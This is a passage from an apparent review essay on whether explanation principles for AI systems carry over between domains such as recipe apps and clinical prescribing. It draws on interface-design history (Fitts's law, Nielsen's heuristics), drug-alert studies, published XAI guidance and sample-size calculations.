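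If this theory is right, the important distinction is between outputs that a user can check and outputs that nobody can check in advance, and both domains contain both kinds. A recipe app that warns of peanuts can highlight "satay sauce" in the ingredients, and a prescribing system that warns of a drug interaction can highlight the other drug on the patient's list. The user can check either warning in seconds. Nobody can check in advance that a diner will enjoy the soup or that a patient will respond to an antidepressant, because the outcome depends partly on things that neither the person nor the system can detect.

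Even when people can check an explanation, how much it helps should depend on their skill. Fok and Weld imagine a system that identifies only 10% of images correctly but lets people recognise every correct answer. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 82% by accepting the system's correct answers and solving the rest unaided (10 + 0.8 × 90). Someone who is right 50% of the time alone would reach 55%. The more skilled person gains 2 points and the less skilled person gains 5, so a design that helps novices could also help experts, but less than half as much.

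In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians often accepted wrong answers when they thought the cited medical passages supported those answers. This happened even though cited passages ought to be a favourable case, since a doctor can compare them with the advice. In practice, an explanation that only seems checkable may be more dangerous than one that clearly cannot be checked.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* disputes the theory, arguing that an explanation can also help people make better use of information elsewhere, even if it doesn't prove the answer. The highlighted hotel reviews are a possible example. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Fok and Weld want people and AI together to do better than either does alone, whereas the hotel-review result is that people were more accurate with the explanation than without it. When the AI is much better than the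 person, an explanation could produce that improvement just by persuading people to follow the AI.

### The case for separate rules in each domain

Rudin holds that interpretability, or how well people can understand a model, has no all-purpose definition. Using only a few terms makes a model easier to follow when each input is meaningful by itself, such as age or a history of strokes. This doesn't help with photographs, because a model that used only a few pixels would be no easier to understand. Rudin's colleagues built a model for bird photographs that compares parts of the image with typical examples, such as the head or throat of a particular species, much as a birdwatcher might.

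Knowledge of the subject also limits what a sensible model can look like. Experts may know that a risk can only rise as some measurement rises, or that a prediction must obey a law of physics. Researchers choose among many measures of accuracy to suit the problem, and Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, see no reason to expect a single measure of interpretability either.

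In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Rudin and colleagues argue that high-stakes decisions need very different treatment from low-stakes ones, such as choosing advertisements. They think low-stakes decisions probably don't need interpretable models at all. By that standard, most recipe apps could do without one, while a hospital should use a model that doctors can understand directly instead of adding explanations to one they can't. Lessons from improving a recipe app's explanations would then apply to the wrong kind of clinical system. Some food decisions are also high-stakes, however, such as choosing a recipe for someone with a nut allergy.

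The chest X-ray experiment with boxes and example images supports the case for specificity, since the box's advantage depended on the doctor's specialty even within medicine. The matching results for alien recipes and alien medicines are weak evidence against Rudin, since the researchers had removed the subject knowledge that makes domains different. But Rudin's preferred remedy, models that are understandable by design, lacks support from studies of decisions. According to Fok and Weld, experiments have found no significant difference between people's performance with these models and their performance with explanations added afterwards.

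Domain-specific requirements can still fit within a general form, and Rudin's own work supplies one. For models made of logical rules, Rudin recommends choosing the one with the lowest value of

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of terms.

The number λ (lambda) is the increase in error rate that a designer would accept to remove one term. Suppose a model with three terms is wrong 12% of the time and a model with six is wrong 10% of the time. If λ is 1 percentage point, the totals are 12 + 3 = 15 and 10 + 6 = 16, and the shorter model is better because its total is lower. If λ is half a point, the totals are 13.5 and 13, so the longer model is better. Designers working for a recipe app and a hospital could use the same formula and choose different models because they value accuracy differently.

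Rudin and colleagues extend this formula to other kinds of model by replacing the number of terms with any penalty that suits the domain. A formula that general fits every result and gives a designer little guidance. Their rule of thumb for choosing a type of model is more useful, because it depends mostly on the data. They recommend rules and decision trees for fairly clean tables, especially those with categories that interact in complex ways, and specially structured neural networks for raw images and text. That advice would group a recipe app that uses cooking times and ingredients with a drug system that uses diagnoses and test results, and photographs of food with X-rays.

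## How interface design principles became general

Narayanan and colleagues took interface design as their model for what explanation research might achieve. Interface design has several kinds of principles. Fitts's law is an equation that predicts how long a movement takes. Heuristics are rules of thumb, such as "be consistent". Researchers have also written longer guidelines and checked them against existing products. The evidence for these principles ranges from decades of measurement to one person's ratings, so whether explanations can be expected to have similar principles depends on the kind of principle.

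### An equation whose constants change

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Fitts described how long people take to make a quick, aimed movement. A common version of the law is

MT = a + b × log₂(D/W + 1),

where MT is the movement time, D is the distance to the target and W is the target's width. The logarithm gives the difficulty of the movement in bits, so small, distant targets are the hardest. Researchers estimate a and b by timing people.

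A button 1 cm wide and 7 cm from the pointer has a difficulty of log₂(8) = 3 bits. Moving it to 3 cm away lowers the difficulty to log₂(4) = 2 bits. To calculate the time saved, a designer needs the constants a and b for the device. MacKenzie, Sellen and Buxton (1991), in *A Comparison of Input Devices in Elemental Pointing and Dragging Tasks*, measured these constants by having 12 people point at targets and drag objects between them. The last two columns below apply their constants to the button.

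| Device and task | a (ms) | b (ms per bit) | Time at 7 cm (ms) | Time at 3 cm (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, pointing | −107 | 223 | 562 | 339 |
| Trackball, pointing | 75 | 300 | 975 | 675 |
| Mouse, dragging | 135 | 249 | 882 | 633 |
| Trackball, dragging | −349 | 688 | 1,715 | 1,027 |

The closer target is faster in every row, but the time saved ranges from about 0.2 to 0.7 seconds. The ranking of the two layouts therefore carries over between devices, but the size of the difference does not. A designer working with a new device could expect the closer button to be faster, but would have to measure b to know whether the time saved was enough to justify a redesign.

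The constants can differ a lot even for the same device. MacKenzie and colleagues cite a 1978 study in which people selected text with a mouse at 10.4 bits per second, or about 96 milliseconds per bit. In their own study, the mouse took more than twice as long per bit. The earlier study used a different task and an older version of the equation.

The ranking of devices was less stable than the ranking of layouts. MacKenzie and colleagues also tested a stylus on a tablet. It scored slightly higher than the mouse for pointing (4.9 against 4.5 bits per second, adjusted for errors) and slightly lower for dragging (3.6 against 4.0).

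The alien experiments are more like the comparison of layouts. Extra lines took longer to read in both domains, just as extra distance takes longer to cross with any device, and the time per line changed from one round of experiments to the next. Comparing rules with heatmaps or with similar cases is more like comparing a mouse with a stylus, so Fitts's law is no reason to expect the ranking of explanation formats to stay the same across tasks.

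Fitts's law also rests on far more measurement than any finding about explanations. *Towards a Standard for Pointing Device Evaluation* (Soukoreff and MacKenzie, 2004) lists mice, trackballs, styluses, joysticks and touchscreens among the devices the law fits, and reviews 24 published models of the mouse alone. MacKenzie's 1991 experiment used 16 combinations of distance and width, whereas Narayanan and colleagues tested rule sets of only three lengths (2, 6 and 10 lines), too few to establish that each extra line adds the same amount of time.

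Soukoreff and MacKenzie warn against using Fitts's law to predict outside the range of difficulties used to estimate its constants, and the law doesn't cover tapping on the spot. They also say that no satisfactory theory of human movement explains why it works. So a principle can become general through repeated measurement before anyone understands it, as long as the measurements are comparable. For decades they often weren't, because researchers used so many versions of the equation. An international standard for testing pointing devices came only in 2002.

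### Where the heuristics came from

The best-known interface principles are much looser than an equation. Nielsen and Molich (1990), in *Heuristic evaluation of user interfaces*, listed nine heuristics, including "prevent errors" and "good error messages". They drew on several years of teaching and consulting, and kept the list short enough to teach in one lecture. In a heuristic evaluation, a few people inspect an interface against such a list and note any problems. Nielsen (2024), in *How I Developed the 10 Usability Heuristics*, admits that the first version was a matter of opinion, which he and Molich had drawn up to grade students' exercises.

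Nielsen (1994), in *Enhancing the Explanatory Power of Usability Heuristics*, tried to put the list on a firmer basis. He took 101 rules from seven published lists and rated how well each rule explained each of 249 usability problems, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (completely), for a total of 25,149 ratings. The problems came from 11 earlier projects, six with graphical interfaces, three with telephone interfaces and two with text-only interfaces.

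A factor analysis, which groups ratings that rise and fall together, needed dozens of factors to account for most of the variation. If a few broad causes lay behind most of the problems, rules about the same cause would have received high ratings on the same problems, and a few factors would have been enough.

| Number of factors | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12% |
| 7 | 30% |
| 25 | 62% |
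| 53 | 90% |

Nielsen concluded that usability problems have many different causes, and that 53 rules would be too many for evaluators to use.

In a second, more encouraging analysis, Nielsen counted a problem as explained if at least one rule in a set accounted for a major part of it. A rule about consistency explained 23% of the problems. Adding "speak the user's language" raised the total to 39%, and the ten best rules together explained 85%. The two analyses are compatible because a rule can describe a problem's main fault without covering much of what distinguishes that problem from others.

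The 85% is probably too high for new interfaces, because Nielsen chose the ten rules to fit these 249 problems. It also applies to a set of ten existing rules that differs from the list that became famous. Nielsen made the famous list from the names of the seven strongest factors, plus rules about simple design and recovering from errors. He later added a tenth heuristic, on help and documentation. In 2024, Nielsen wrote that ten factors had explained "most of the problems", but in the 1994 figures, ten factors accounted for less than 40% of the variation.

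Another reason for caution is that Nielsen did all the rating alone. Seven of the 11 projects had also used heuristic evaluation to look for problems, so evaluators may have missed faults that no heuristic described. Nielsen also left open whether the new list would work well for finding unnoticed problems, which is the main purpose of heuristic evaluation.

Nielsen classed 82 of the problems as serious because they could cause long delays or stop people from finishing a task. Three of the five rules that best explained the minor problems were missing from the top ten for serious ones. These were about using the user's language, keeping the design simple and providing shortcuts. Some of the difference is only wording, since the serious list did include a closely related rule about familiar concepts. Still, two domains such as recipes and medicine could share a list of principles but need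 to rank them differently.

Nielsen argues that the heuristics have lasted 30 years, through the arrival of the web and mobile phones, because they concern basic mismatches between people and machines. Their vagueness probably helped too. "Be consistent" leaves designers to decide what a new screen should be consistent with, so new technology can hardly make it wrong. Nielsen describes heuristics as rough rules that sometimes conflict, and leaves the details to narrower guidelines. One of these advises online shops to show products such as handbags in use so that customers can judge their size, which is no help in designing project-management software.

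A heuristic for explanations could last as long as those for interface design and leave as much for the designer to decide. "Keep it short" would suit both a recipe app and a hospital, but a designer following it might cut the line that would have shown a doctor that the advice was wrong.

Other users of heuristic evaluation wrote their own lists, including some for single domains. Setia Hermawati and Glyn Lawson warned in a 2016 review that a lack of rigorous validation made the usefulness of domain-specific heuristics difficult to judge (cited in Amershi, Weld and colleagues' 2019 paper, *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*). Comparing these lists fairly with the general one is also hard because, as Nielsen pointed out, experts who receive one list can't forget what they know from the others. The number of specialised lists is therefore poor evidence that domains need them.

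### Eighteen guidelines and twenty products

Some of the older heuristics are hard to apply to systems that learn from data. Consistency was the most useful rule in Nielsen's analysis, but Amershi and colleagues note that a search engine may give two people different results for the same query, and that autocomplete may change its suggestions after an update. Errors are also difficult to prevent when a system relies on uncertain guesses.

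The team, mostly from Microsoft, therefore set out to write general guidelines for products that use AI. They collected 168 candidates from research papers, industry guidance and articles, then merged and filtered them until 18 remained. They dropped advice that was too vague to design for directly, such as "build trust", and advice that fitted only one kind of product, which is partly why the list is so general.

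Next, 49 design practitioners looked for examples of each guideline in 20 popular products. The products came from ten categories, such as navigation, email, music recommendation and web search. After the researchers removed duplicates and misunderstandings, 785 responses remained:

| Practitioner's judgement | Responses |
|---|---|
| The product follows the guideline | 313 |
| The product violates it | 277 |
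| Neutral | 89 |
| The guideline does not apply | 106 |

The guidelines were relevant to a wide range of products. Amershi and colleagues name two exceptions. Nobody found an example of a social network limiting what it does when in doubt, or of an activity tracker updating cautiously. Both behaviors may be hard to observe in a single session.

Some guidelines applied less often for a clear reason. Advice about when to interrupt the user matters little for a product that acts only when asked. In other cases, practitioners disagreed. A guideline can seem irrelevant because the evaluator hasn't thought of the people it would protect. One practitioner saw no way for a navigation app to be biased, while another noticed that a navigation app didn't let users set a walking speed and was designed as if they were all healthy.

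Guideline 11, on explanation, is "Make clear why the system did what it did." Practitioners rarely thought it was irrelevant, and it had one of the highest numbers of violations. One navigation app violated it by recommending the "best route" without giving its criteria, while another satisfied it by labelling its choice as the fastest route.

This is reasonable evidence that designers can imagine a use for explanations in many products, but not that explanations improve decisions. Amershi and colleagues tested whether the guidelines were relevant and clear, and did not compare users of products that followed them with users of products that didn't. They also cite research suggesting that explanations may matter less for low-stakes choices, such as music, than for medical or financial decisions.

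Guideline 11 also applies widely because it leaves the format of the explanation open. Two words under a map would satisfy it, and a full page of feature attributions might too. Amershi and colleagues say that more work is needed on the level of explanation people want. A hospital would need to know this before borrowing a design from a recipe app.

The practitioners tested products that predate current language-model assistants. Guideline 11 would be harder to check for these assistants, because an evaluator might count it as satisfied whenever an assistant gave a plausible reason, without knowing whether that reason accurately described what the model did.

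None of the 20 products suggested recipes or helped doctors make decisions. Amershi and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between general and specialised advice, and expect that fields such as robot-assisted surgery may need their own guidelines. Microsoft's web page *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* offers teams a workbook for deciding which guidelines to prioritise and how to apply them.

### From general principles to a drug alert

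Prescribing software is a closer test of whether interface principles carry over to medicine. When a doctor orders a drug that could interact badly with one the patient already takes, the software can show an alert with a short reason. *Interface design principles for usable decision support* (Horsky, Schiff and colleagues, 2012) reviews reports on such systems. Its recommendations include consistent design, controlled terminology and advice that appears at the time and place of the decision. A companion review, *Design of decision support interventions for medication prescribing* (Horsky, Phansalkar and colleagues, 2013), turns general principles into detailed rules.

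| General principle | Rule for prescribing alerts |
|---|---|
| Use few colours, consistently | Five or six at most, with red and orange reserved for warnings and abnormal values |
| Be concise | Messages under ten words, with details behind a link |
| Use words the user knows | Label the button "Cancel"; to a doctor, "Discontinue" means stopping a drug the patient already takes |
| Avoid capital letters, which slow reading | Make an exception for drug names that look alike, as in "chlorproMAZINE" and "chlorproPAMIDE" |
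| Don't interrupt without good reason | Only the most serious interactions should open a box that demands a response |

A recipe app could adopt everything in the left column. The researchers needed to know how doctors work and which mistakes they make to write the right column. The rule about capitals shows this most clearly. Medicine required an exception to the general principle, because following it strictly would have made two very different drugs easier to confuse.

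These rules had limited evidence behind them. Published studies seldom described their interfaces in detail, so the 2013 review relied heavily on the experience of people who had installed or used the systems. In *Applying human factors principles to alert design increases efficiency*, Russ, Zillich and colleagues (2014) redesigned the alerts used in US Veterans Affairs hospitals, following guidelines for warning labels and Nielsen's principles, and tested the result. The new alerts set out the risks in a table, placed related information together and expanded to fit the text so nobody had to scroll.

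Twenty prescribers worked through the same three invented patient cases with both designs, at least two weeks apart. Half started with the old design and half with the new one.

| Median result | Old alerts | New alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing errors, out of a possible 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Time to resolve the alerts for one patient | 85 seconds | 56 seconds |

The prescribers did better with the new alerts even though they had all used the hospital's system for at least a year and had no training on the redesign. The scoring also makes the result more convincing. A pharmacist and a physician had agreed on the correct responses beforehand, and prescribers made an error if they ignored a valid alert or acted on an inappropriate one. A design that only made people obey alerts would not have improved scores on the inappropriate ones.

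The experiment included only 20 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The researchers also changed many features at once, so the effect of each principle is unknown. Guidelines for industrial warnings recommend words such as "danger" and "caution" to signal how serious a hazard is. Russ and colleagues rejected this general advice, partly because a drug's danger often depends on facts about the patient that the software doesn't have. They named the type of problem instead, such as "low creatinine clearance", a sign of poor kidney function.

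The redesign took eight months and involved physicians, pharmacists and a nurse practitioner. The team started from general principles but needed clinical knowledge to apply them and an experiment to find out whether the redesign worked.

### When a failure is easy to see

The comparison between explanations and interfaces works best for reading and finding information. An explanation is part of a screen, and there is no obvious reason why legible text or a well-organised table would help with drug alerts but not with explanations. The column layout that Yuan and colleagues tested saved time, which fits this view.

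Decisions are a harder case. With an interface, users can usually see whether they have reached their goal. Someone who presses the wrong button sees the wrong page open, and so does a designer watching them. But if an explanation persuades a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis, nothing on the screen shows the mistake. The doctor moves on to the next patient, perhaps more confident, as participants were in the paper-matching experiment.

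This difference affects how easily designers can learn from small tests. Nielsen recommends testing an interface with about five users at a time. If a label confuses 40% of users, the chance that at least one of the five will stumble is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, and the designer can see it happen. Suppose instead that an explanation lowers the accuracy of decisions from 80% to 75%. Five people making 20 decisions each would make about 25 errors instead of 20. To notice any difference, the designer would need to know the right answers and have a comparison group, and even then chance could easily produce a difference that small.

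It would therefore be difficult to build principles for explanations the way Nielsen did for interfaces. He could assemble 249 usability problems because evaluators had spotted them on the screen or seen users struggle with them. An evaluator can notice a missing "undo" button by inspection, but can't tell by looking at a heatmap whether it will lead radiologists to miss a tumour.

Some interface failures are just as hard to notice. A doctor who dismisses a drug alert may never learn that the patient came to harm. In the 2013 review, Horsky and colleagues describe how clinicians who see many trivial alerts learn to dismiss them almost automatically, including the critical ones. Clinicians can also come to assume that an order is safe whenever such a sensitive system shows no alert. To count such errors, Russ and colleagues had to invent patients and agree on the right answers in advance,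 much as researchers do when they test explanations.

Some explanations fail visibly, as when a recipe app warns of peanuts and highlights "butternut squash" as the reason.

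## What a shared set of explanation principles would need

Several organisations have published principles or guidance for explaining AI systems. Any of these could be a starting point for a shared set covering recipes and clinical decisions, if it gave designers enough detail to choose between explanation formats and someone had tested its advice on people.

### The published lists

In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, written for the US standards agency NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) say that an explainable system should give reasons for its outputs or processes. Those reasons should be understandable to the intended users and accurately reflect how the system produced the output. The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output. For example, a system built to classify birds should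 not name a species when someone uploads a picture of an apple.

These principles apply to recipes as easily as to drugs because Phillips and colleagues leave the details to the designer. They state that "one-size-fits-all explanations do not exist" and that the right explanation depends on the situation, the task and the audience. They recognise that their principles can conflict, since a short explanation that everyone understands may leave out much of what the system did. They think brevity is right for a tornado warning but give no rule for balancing brevity against completeness in a clinic.

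Phillips and colleagues drew on a public workshop and public comments to develop the four principles. They review experiments on how well people understand explanations, including the alien studies, but they did not test whether people decide better when designers follow the principles. They present the list as a guide for future measurement.

A UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives domain a much larger role. Its 2020 guidance with The Alan Turing Institute, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, is for organisations that use AI to make decisions about people. The guidance is not a statutory code, and the ICO put it under review after a new data law in June 2025. One part, *What are the contextual factors?*, lists five things to consider when choosing an explanation: the domain, the decision's impact on the person, the type of data, the urgency and the audience. The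 ICO calls domain "perhaps the most crucial determiner".

The ICO expects people to want information about a system's safety and performance in safety-critical settings, and evidence of fairness where discrimination is a concern. For online shopping, it recommends giving at least the basic reasons for a suggestion and saying who is responsible for it. A recipe app could follow this advice by giving its main reason and a contact address, while a hospital would also tell patients how well the system performs.

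This is more practical than a general call for clarity, but it mostly concerns what an explanation should contain and leaves open whether the reasons should appear as rules, similar cases or feature attributions. It also focuses on the people a decision affects, so its advice for a hospital is mainly about patients, not the doctors who use the system.

The ICO based the five factors on research, particularly with members of the public, into why people want explanations. This research is good evidence of what people want, but not of which explanations improve decisions. In the 2020 nutrition study, people making decisions preferred the format that left them more likely to follow wrong advice.

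The most recent list is a technical specification from two international standards bodies (ISO/IEC, 2025). It describes ways to meet the explainability goals of different groups, such as users, developers, auditors and regulators. It classifies explanations as numeric, visual, textual, structured, example-based or interactive, and includes the audience's expertise among the factors that shape what people need. It is organised mainly by group and method rather than by domain. It also has a section on evaluating explanations, and the ISO/IEC draft includes confirmation bias and excessive persuasion in its list of concerns. The specification catalogues options more than it ranks them by how well people performed with them.

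Suppose a designer has to decide whether a set of rules should introduce two new concepts or four. The NIST principles call for explanations the user understands, the ICO recommends plain language, and the ISO/IEC specification directs attention to the user's expertise. This is sensible advice, but the designer still doesn't know how much the two extra concepts would burden the user. Ziadeh and Knoche complain more generally that guidelines such as "consider user goals" give a designer little help unless they specify which features to change and how.

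### What a testable principle would include

A principle that could guide such a choice needs a named task and outcome, the expected direction and rough size of the effect, the conditions under which the principle applies, and a result that would prove it wrong.

The principle "use examples" is neither right nor wrong until someone specifies whether users are predicting the system's output or making a decision, whether the aim is speed, satisfaction or accuracy, and whether examples are being compared with another format or with no explanation.

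The size of an effect matters when designers have to weigh it against another. If explanations slow down a company's fraud analysts, the company would want to know roughly how many errors the extra time would prevent. Fitts's law is useful to interface designers partly because its constants let them make this kind of calculation.

Before testing a principle in a new domain, researchers should state the conditions under which they expect it to hold. Otherwise, they could explain away any failure. If a format worked for one group of home cooks, they could blame its failure among pharmacists on expertise and its failure among other home cooks on time pressure.

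Finally, a principle should be specific enough that a study could show it to be wrong. Microsoft's guideline "Make clear why the system did what it did" contains no prediction about users, so evaluators can check whether a product follows the guideline but not whether the guideline is mistaken.

### A draft principle on new concepts

The response times in the alien experiments are precise enough to support a first draft:

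> When lay people apply an unfamiliar set of rules to one case, each concept that is new to them adds 4 to 9 seconds to the time they take to answer correctly. This applies to any subject, to sets of one to five new concepts, and to readers without a time limit. The principle fails in a domain if an experiment there finds that the whole 95% confidence interval for the time added by each new concept is below 2 seconds.

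Some parts of this have much better support than others.

| Part | Support |
|---|---|
| Applying rules to one case | Good for the average of three tasks; the analysis assumed the same delay in each |
| Time to a correct answer | Good |
| More concepts take longer | Good; the direction was the same in both rounds and both cover stories |
| 4 to 9 seconds each | Moderate; four estimates from 4.6 to 8.4 seconds, all from one team's handwritten rules |
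| Lay people | Partial; the analysis included only people who passed a practice test |
| Any subject | Lacking beyond two invented domains |
| One to five concepts, no time limit | These were the conditions of the experiments; the effect outside them is unknown |
| Familiar concepts do not count | Lacking; a guess based on how experts group information |
| The 2-second limit | A choice about what is too small to matter |

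If an experiment on loan rules found a delay of 0.5 seconds per concept, give or take 1 second, the interval would run from −0.5 to 1.5 seconds and the principle would fail for loans. If it found a delay of 1.5 seconds, give or take 3, the result would be inconclusive, because the interval would include both no delay and a delay of more than 4 seconds.

A designer who cut the number of new concepts from four to two could expect to save a lay reader 8 to 18 seconds. For a cardiologist, the saving would depend on which concepts were new to them. "Heart failure" wouldn't be new, but a risk category invented by the software would. The exception for familiar concepts is therefore the most important part of the draft for clinical use, but nobody has tested it.

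Researchers could run that test without doctors by teaching half of the participants the names and meanings of the concepts the day before the experiment, then giving everyone the same rules. If the delay was much shorter for the people who had learned the concepts, that would be some evidence for the exception. An experiment with doctors could then check whether years of using the concepts have a similar effect to a day of training.

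The draft also doesn't imply that fewer concepts lead to better decisions. In the 2018 medicine experiment, extra chunks slowed people down but raised accuracy. A hospital might accept a 6-second delay if an added concept helped doctors notice a dangerous prescription.

### How many people a test would need

Testing a principle in a second domain takes more people than finding the effect in the first. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, and each person sees only one format in one domain. If d is the effect in standard deviations, the number of people needed is

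- 2 × 7.85 / d² per group, to compare two formats in one domain;
- 4 × 7.85 / d² per group, to compare the format's effect between two domains.

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Comparing domains doubles the number needed per group because the result contains chance error from four groups instead of two. It also doubles the number of groups, so the total is four times as large.

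| Aim | Size of d | Groups | Total people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a format's effect in one domain | 0.3 | 2 | about 350 |
| Detect a difference in its effect between two domains | 0.3 | 4 | about 1,400 |
| Detect a smaller difference between two domains | 0.15 | 4 | about 5,600 |

On a 100-question test with a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.3 standard deviations is three more correct answers. Researchers need about 1,400 people to detect the difference if a format gives cooks that benefit and doctors none, and 5,600 if it gives doctors half the benefit. The larger sample is 16 times the size needed to detect the benefit for cooks.

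An effect of 0.3 may be optimistic. Haag found an average benefit of 0.09 from adding explanations to AI advice, and an experiment in a single domain would need about 3,900 people to detect an effect that small.

Showing that an effect is the *same* in both domains is harder still, because a study that is too small can miss a difference. Researchers would have to choose a margin, such as 0.15, and show that the difference between domains lies within it. With that margin, a standard equivalence test would need about 6,100 people for an 80% chance of showing this, even if the two effects were equal.

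Half of the 5,600 people in the last row of the table would be clinicians, about six times the 457 who took part in the chest X-ray test of heatmaps. Recruiting more cooks wouldn't make up for having too few clinicians. If 457 clinicians were divided between two formats, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.26 or more between the domains, even with an unlimited number of cooks.

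A study would need far fewer people if each person used both formats. If people's scores with the two formats have a correlation of 0.5, every total in the table falls to a quarter, from 5,600 people to 1,400, for example. However, people may carry what they learned from the first format into the second. The drug-alert researchers limited this by spacing out the two designs and varying their order.

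### Why two domains are not enough

Even a perfect comparison of recipes and drugs would reveal little about lending or fraud. Suppose two very large experiments find that a format's effect is exactly 0.3 for recipes and 0.1 for drugs. To predict the effect in lending, a designer needs to know how much it typically varies between domains, because that variation largely determines the width of the prediction interval, and two domains are too few to estimate it well.

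With two domains, the estimated standard deviation of the effects is 0.2 / √2, or 0.14. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 4.5, assuming that the true effects follow a bell curve and the researchers picked the domains at random. The effects might hardly vary between domains, or they might vary so much that the first two results would not help predict the effect in a third domain. Recruiting more cooks and doctors would not narrow this range, because there would still be only two domains. If ten domains gave the same estimate, the interval would be 0.10 to 0.26.

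Ten experiments with 350 people each would need 3,500 people, fewer than a single comparison would need to detect a difference of 0.15. Chance would typically put each result off by about 0.1, but together the results would give a much better idea of how far effects vary. Different teams could run the experiments, provided they used the same formats and measured the same outcome.

Varying the features that usually change with the subject would also help. For instance, researchers could test recipes and prescriptions with and without a timer. If the timer changed the ranking of formats in the same way for both subjects, the boundary condition should mention time pressure rather than medicine. Repeating this for expertise and type of data would begin to fill in the table of tasks and explanation methods that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed.

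### What studies would have to report

Researchers can combine experiments from different teams only if each team records the features that might explain why their results differ. In the 2025 survey by Ziadeh and Knoche, only one study reported how complex its task was. Earlier researchers had measured complexity by the number of variables a person has to consider, with four counting as low, eight as medium and twelve as high. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether an explanation failed because of its format or because the task was too easy to need an explanation.

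Only one study reported the severity of its cases, meaning how extreme they were. An admissions officer may not look at the explanation for a university applicant with outstanding grades, because the decision is easy, but has more reason to read it when the applicant's record is mixed. Two studies of the same explanation format could therefore reach opposite conclusions because one included more borderline applicants.

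Ziadeh and Knoche recommend that researchers support participants' ratings of their own expertise with evidence such as qualifications and years of experience. They also want researchers to describe the data, including the number and type of variables.

Ziadeh and Knoche used their categories to examine why some studies find over-reliance and others don't. In all four studies that found no over-reliance, domain experts did a task that resembled their own work. Many of the studies that found it had recruited Mechanical Turk workers for tasks in which they had no stake. The researchers suggest that people without a reason to care put less effort into checking advice.

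This is a plausible boundary condition, but the evidence for it has problems. They count nine studies with over-reliance, but their breakdown by type of participant adds up to ten. The experts also differed from the online workers in both knowledge and motivation, so the comparison can't show which mattered. Expertise doesn't always prevent over-reliance either, since the physicians who compared boxes with example images usually misdiagnosed the chest X-ray when the advice was wrong.

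### The case for using the same format everywhere

A shared format might be worth having even if it isn't the best in every domain. People bring expectations from one system to the next, which is one reason interface designers value consistency. Someone with diabetes who has learned to read feature attributions in a recipe app might understand them immediately in a system that predicts health risks. A different format might suit health risks slightly better but take longer to learn.

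The danger is that people will also expect the two systems to *reason* alike. *Transferable XAI* reports experiments on this problem. In the first, 400 people learned to predict the outputs of two related systems. For some, one system predicted the risk of heart disease and the other the risk of diabetes. For the rest, the systems predicted levels of two sizes of airborne particle pollution, PM2.5 and PM10.

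The basic explanation was a table showing how much weight each input had in the system. A linked explanation also showed how one system's weights would have to change to match the other's. In one example, body mass index counted about as much for heart disease as for diabetes, age counted 1.6 times as much, and blood sugar counted 5.1 times less and in the opposite direction. If a rise in blood sugar added 10 points to the diabetes score, it would subtract about 2 points from the heart disease score, so anyone who assumed the systems worked alike would be wrong by about 12 points.

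In a preliminary study with 16 students, participants who saw no explanation for the second system tended to reuse what they had learned about the first. In the main experiment, participants who saw the linked explanation predicted the second system best, ahead of those who saw a separate explanation for it.

The second experiment, with 222 people, kept the prediction the same but changed some of the inputs. For example, one health system used blood pressure and body mass index, while the other used weight and height. The linked explanation therefore needed a grid relating the inputs of one system to those of the other. For health risks, it helped people predict the second system's output no more than a plain explanation of that system did. It was more successful for air pollution, which the researchers attribute to the more complicated conversions in the health version. However, they did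 not test whether the explanation's benefit differed between the two topics.

The researchers report that linked explanations take more mental effort, but they listed no measure of workload among their outcomes. They inferred the extra effort from participants' comments and somewhat lower ratings, so its size is unknown. In the preliminary study for the second experiment, one student found that the grid had too many numbers, and two others, in nursing and public administration, did not understand it. The main sessions took about 70 minutes, and participants could earn bonuses for accuracy. Someone checking a health app between other tasks would probably put in less effort and might gain less.

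These experiments support explaining the differences between related systems. They don't show that a consistent format helps, because everyone saw the same kind of table for both systems. The researchers think their method is unsuitable for very different applications, such as house prices and medical diagnosis, so it would probably not help someone move from a recipe system to a drug system.

To test directly whether a consistent explanation format helps, researchers could teach half of the participants to use a recipe system with rules and the other half to use one with feature attributions. Everyone would then move to a prescription system, with a random half of each group keeping the same format and the rest switching. If consistency helps, people who keep their format should do better than those who switch, whichever format they started with. The researchers should also count how often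 people wrongly apply what they learned about recipes to drugs, since a familiar screen could make that mistake more common.

### The case for fitting explanations to the person

Other researchers think the search for one good format is misguided because people want different things. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn and Alikhani (2025) report a 2022 survey of 698 people. Each person imagined one of six situations, such as a loan refusal, a medical diagnosis, a traffic delay or a film recommendation, and ranked six kinds of explanation for the AI system's output.

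Overall, people preferred a complete list of reasons. After a loan refusal, however, they preferred a counterfactual, such as the income that would have secured the loan, or a comparison with someone who had been given one. For the traffic delay, they rated a comparison with their usual journey about as highly as the complete list. Ahn and Alikhani argue that designers should adapt explanations to both the situation and the user.

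The survey measured preferences about imagined events, so it can't show that the favoured explanations would lead to better decisions. The differences between scenarios are evidence for fitting an explanation to the situation, which a shared principle could do by stating the conditions under which it applies. Those differences alone don't show that two people who were refused the same loan need different explanations.

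Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, tested personalisation more directly. They built 92 versions of a model that predicts demand for rental bikes. The versions had similar accuracy but produced different charts, some with more inputs or finer detail than others. They had 108 people with management experience rate how helpful various versions were. An algorithm used these ratings to choose a version for each of 53 people, and the other 55 received one at random. Everyone then wrote five business insights based on their charts.

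The algorithm chose 44 different versions for the 53 people, which Rosenberger and colleagues interpret as a sign of distinct individual needs. But choosing versions at random would produce about 40 different ones on average, so the variety is weak evidence by itself. The researchers also found that individuals rated some features consistently, which is better evidence that they had real preferences.

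Matching charts to those preferences made no clear difference. Participants' insights scored an average of 1.82 out of 6 with personalised charts and 1.88 with random ones, and the two groups rated their charts as almost equally useful. Rosenberger and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too simple for the choice of chart to matter.

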